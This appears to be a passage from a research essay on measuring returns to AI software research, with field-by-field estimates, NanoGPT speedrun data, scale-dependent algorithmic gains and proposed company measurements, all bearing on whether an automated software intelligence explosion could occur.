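|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) | None (none to 0.7) |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 0.8 (none to 7.4) |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 2.3 (none to 5.7) |
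| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 3.3 (none to 6.5) |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 4.1 (none to 8.0) |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 5.2 (0.7 to 7.6) |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 7.9 (2.4 to 9.4) |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.)

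The last column's assumptions favour a strong feedback loop. If the chip supply is fixed and labour's share in research is one half, every estimate halves, and only SAT solvers stay above 1. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for more capable models would push the AI estimates back up.

These numbers provide little evidence about the shape of the decline, because the method assumes that returns were constant over the period the data cover. An estimate of 1.89 is equally consistent with returns that stayed at 1.89 for a decade and with returns that fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

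Comparing old fields with young ones might be a better test. If returns fall as a field matures, chess and linear programming should have lower returns than language models, and they do. But SAT solvers are also decades old and have the highest estimate in the table. The intervals are so wide that the ordering could easily be due to chance.

Estimated returns depend about as much on how research input is measured as on which field is studied. Ho and Whitfill also replaced papers with OpenAI's staff, which grew by 0.85 natural-log units a year, and its computing budget, which grew by 1.3. They give compute two thirds of the weight and put software progress at 1.1 units a year. Those figures imply returns of about 0.96 for language models, half of what they got from counting papers.

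### How precise a measurement would have to be

Suppose the straight line is right, and someone measures r today, when it is 1.7, and again three OOMs later, when it is 1.2. For the drop of 0.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, so that standard error can be at most 0.255. If the two measurements are independent and equally precise, each can have a standard error of at most 0.255/√2, or about 0.18.

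Even that gives only a 50% chance of success, because random error would make the measured gap smaller than the true gap half the time. An 80% chance requires standard errors of about 0.13.

Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.65. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it to 0.18 would take about 13 times as much data. The chess estimate, with a standard error of 0.15, is already precise enough, but it needed a decade of frequent measurements. Distinguishing GATE's brake from no decline would be harder still, because r would fall only from 1.70 to 1.54, and each measurement would need a standard error below 0.06.

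The test would also come too late for a forecast, because on Davidson and Houlden's figures, software reaches the second measuring point at about the time AI takes over all AI research. A test after one OOM would come sooner, but under the straight-line form, r would have changed by only 0.17 by then, so this test also needs standard errors of about 0.06.

Some errors cancel, so the task is a little easier than it appears from these numbers. If a researcher overstates the growth of research input by the same proportion in both periods, both values of r are too low, but their ratio is still right. Estimating the shape of the decline therefore depends more on measuring consistently than on getting the level right.

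### The NanoGPT speedrun

The closest thing to a consistent series is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same score at predicting text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half over 82 successive records.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records took. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records and used a language model to estimate the work behind the rest from the code. Up to January 2025, when the training time reached about three minutes, each 1% improvement cost around $200 of labour. Since then, each has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

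Much of this apparent collapse in returns is probably an accounting effect. In an April analysis, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Contestants took almost all of the first 20 from existing research, and the only original invention among them was the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records were inventions. The $200 leaves out what other people had already spent developing the borrowed ideas. In its July analysis, METR found that an original change takes about eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one, which could explain most of the twelvefold rise.

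The period since January 2025 is more informative. Training has become more than twice as fast, while the research input needed for each 1% gain has stayed about the same. METR concludes that β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, was close to zero over this range, but doubts that this would hold over a wider one.

The size of the improvements has also held steady, whereas returns fall in the search models because improvements get smaller as well as rarer. This is weak evidence for constant returns, because a new record has to beat the random variation in training times. Contributors may combine small improvements until they have enough for a record, which would keep the average record improvement large even if individual ideas were yielding less.

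The speedrun can't rule out the straight line because the steady stretch is too short. A 2.3-fold speed-up is less than 0.4 OOMs, over which the straight line would lower r by about 0.06. At r = 1.7 and p = 0.3, each doubling of speed should increase the labour needed for the next 1% improvement by about 13%. METR's labour estimates are far less precise than that. METR multiplied the language model's estimates by 1.58 to match what the contributors reported, and the 95% interval for that correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62.

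The contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that improvements in their own tools and intuitions roughly offset this. So the pool of remaining ideas might be shrinking even though the effort needed to find each improvement has stayed flat.

Turning the record into a value of r exposes another difficulty. Because r depends on *cumulative* effort, at any moment it equals the effort so far multiplied by the gain per dollar:

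| Point in the contest | Cumulative labour | Cost of a 1% gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the fast phase | $50,000 | $200 | 2.5 |
| Start of the steady phase | $50,000 | $2,500 | 0.2 |
| April 2026 | $250,000 | $2,500 | 1.0 |

By this calculation, r fell sharply and then rose fivefold, while the research effort needed for a given gain stayed the same. Neither change means much, because the total omits the research that contestants borrowed. Adding a large fixed amount for that research would raise all three values of r and make the later rise less steep, but nobody knows how large that amount should be.

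Progress over calendar time is an even less reliable sign of how close software is to its limit. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. An observer in June could reasonably have concluded that the record was close to its limit.

One component of software progress, how efficiently the code uses the chips, does seem to be close to its limit. Gundlach's post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates these gains from those that reduce the number of calculations. Between 2019 and 2024, better use of the chips made training GPT-2 perhaps 2.25 times cheaper, though the data are poor enough that the true gain could be close to nothing. During the contest it contributed a speed-up of only about 1.1 times, probably because the starting code was already highly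 optimized. Results in the contest kept improving because other parts of the software still had room to improve. Gundlach expects progress in the contest to reach a limit eventually, but thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude first.

### Gains that depend on scale

The speedrun holds the chips fixed, as a software intelligence explosion would. Most other measurements come from a period when training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and some improvements help more in larger runs.

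Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much this matters. They removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. They also trained modern transformers and older LSTMs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them widened as the models got larger.

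The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, while most other innovations gave about the same small benefit at every scale. When the results are extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, roughly what it took to train a typical notable model in 2023, the innovations tested together give a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The other innovations combined contribute a factor of about 2.6. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

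If training runs had stayed small, progress would have been much slower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the actual history with one in which every run used 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles every 13 months in the second case, against every seven in the first. (Gundlach's post spreads the same fixed-scale gain, a factor of 155, over 11 years where Forethought uses eight, which makes the doubling time about 18 months.)

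A loop on fixed chips should therefore start with lower returns than the historical data suggest. The newer evidence from language models supports multiplying historical returns by about 0.54 (7/13) or by 0.62, the ratio of Gundlach's two totals for 2012–2023. Davidson and Houlden had already multiplied r by a similar factor, 0.56 (9/16), for the same reason, using data on image recognition. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 by 0.54 to 0.62 gives returns of about 1.0 to 1.2, before any further discount for a shortage of experiments.

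A discount for scale changes r all at once, when the stock of chips stops growing, and not gradually as software approaches its limit. Someone who measured returns before and after a freeze on new chips would see a sharp fall and might mistake it for the approach of a ceiling. While the stock is still growing, they could instead miss a real approach to the ceiling, because each larger generation of training runs makes new ideas worth using, which could keep r steady even as the ideas that suit any one scale run out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a similar warning, because software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates and each may have depended on the other.

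Forethought points out that scale dependence could also favour an explosion. If larger runs make new ideas available, a loop that starts with far more compute than anyone has today might find many that researchers have barely explored. But Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate, and a loop on fixed chips would have no more compute than it started with.

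The measured trend also depends on the reference model that researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of increasingly large models that share one design, a transformer divided into specialized parts. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM with the same training budget grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which means no measured progress. If a set of measurements switched reference models partway through, it could show returns falling to zero even though research had not changed.

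### Changing inputs and AI assistance

Estimates of r divide progress by research effort, so a mistake about the growth of effort matters as much as a mistake about progress. Counting only the staff of leading AI companies leaves out academic research, which those companies also use. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate. If academics contribute a smaller share each year, the size of this error also changes, which makes r appear to change even when it is constant.

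A hiring boom can make research returns appear to fall even when they haven't. If research effort suddenly starts growing twice as fast, software's growth rate catches up only gradually. Until it does, dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort understates returns, by as much as half at first. On Erdil and colleagues' estimates for Stockfish, most of the adjustment would take about four years. The number of staff at AI companies has grown very rapidly since 2022, so estimates of returns from this period may be too low.

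Erdil and colleagues note that causation can also run the other way, with people putting more work into a field because it looks promising. If researchers leave when the easy gains run out, effort and progress fall together, which may hide how steeply the returns have fallen.

AI assistance makes the growth of research effort harder to measure. On the Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, total research labour per staff member rose by about a third between March and August 2026, if the staff did everything that AI did not. That adds 0.70 natural-log units a year to the 0.86 that Tadepalli uses for staff growth. If both rates lasted long enough for software to adjust, an observer who counted only people would measure returns of 1.7 when the true value was about 0.9. An error of that size could easily hide the straight-line decline from 1.7 to 1.2.

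Counting AI effort in dollars can mislead in the opposite direction. METR ran AI agents on the speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. The best agents found real improvements of about 1% to 1.5%, which people would have found for roughly $2,500 to $3,750. Most of the agents' cost was for experiments, and METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of them. Adding human and AI spending together would make the cost of a 1% gain appear to rise severalfold, even if the software had just as much room to improve as before.

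AI agents may also take the easy improvements first, leaving people only the hard ones. Returns to human labour would then fall, even though returns to research as a whole might not. By April 2026, the speedrun's history credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a person, but did not record how much compute the agents had used. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest. Data that reflect only human effort are becoming rare, so the records from before 2026 may remain the cleanest available.

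### Measurements that AI companies could make

AI companies have most of the missing data. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. He combines four estimates of this rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 natural-log units a year. The lowest includes only gains that do not depend on scale. With his figure for staff growth, the estimates imply returns from 0.1 to 1.4.

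The most useful measurement would be a private version of the speedrun at a realistic size. Every few months, a company would measure how much compute its latest methods need to reach a fixed level of performance, always comparing against the same reference model. Doing this with several amounts of training compute would separate improvements that work at every scale from those that need larger runs. The company should also measure the compute needed to run the models, because that determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can supply.

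Companies would also need to record how much staff time, AI use and experimentation went into each improvement and each failed idea. The speedrun's contributors said failed ideas took up most of their time, and a list of successes cannot show whether failures are becoming more common. These records would also show whether improvements are getting smaller or only rarer. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it publishes only the totals.

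Observation alone may not be able to separate the exponents behind r, however careful the records are. Erdil and colleagues found that research effort and efficiency moved together so closely in 67 years of American productivity data that the data gave only about as much information for this purpose as three independent years would. The parallel-labour exponent p matters here because it affects where GATE's brake ends the acceleration.

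An experiment could avoid this problem by changing one input and holding the other fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. A company could vary AI labour in the same way, by assigning ten or a hundred times as many agents to some projects with the same chips for experiments. That would measure p directly and show whether extra labour stops helping when experiments are scarce. Repeating the test as software improved would help distinguish a shortage of experiments from a shortage of ideas. Only a company that can afford a leading training run could check whether a discovery works at that scale.

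Once AI does all the research, the measurement becomes much easier, because the company knows exactly how much AI labour it is using. If r starts at 1.7 with a ceiling 10 OOMs up, then after three OOMs software would be improving 1.9 times as fast as at the start on the straight line, and 2.3 times as fast with late damping or a hard wall. If the first doubling took 11 days, a company could see this difference within about three months, by which time its software would be a thousand times more efficient.
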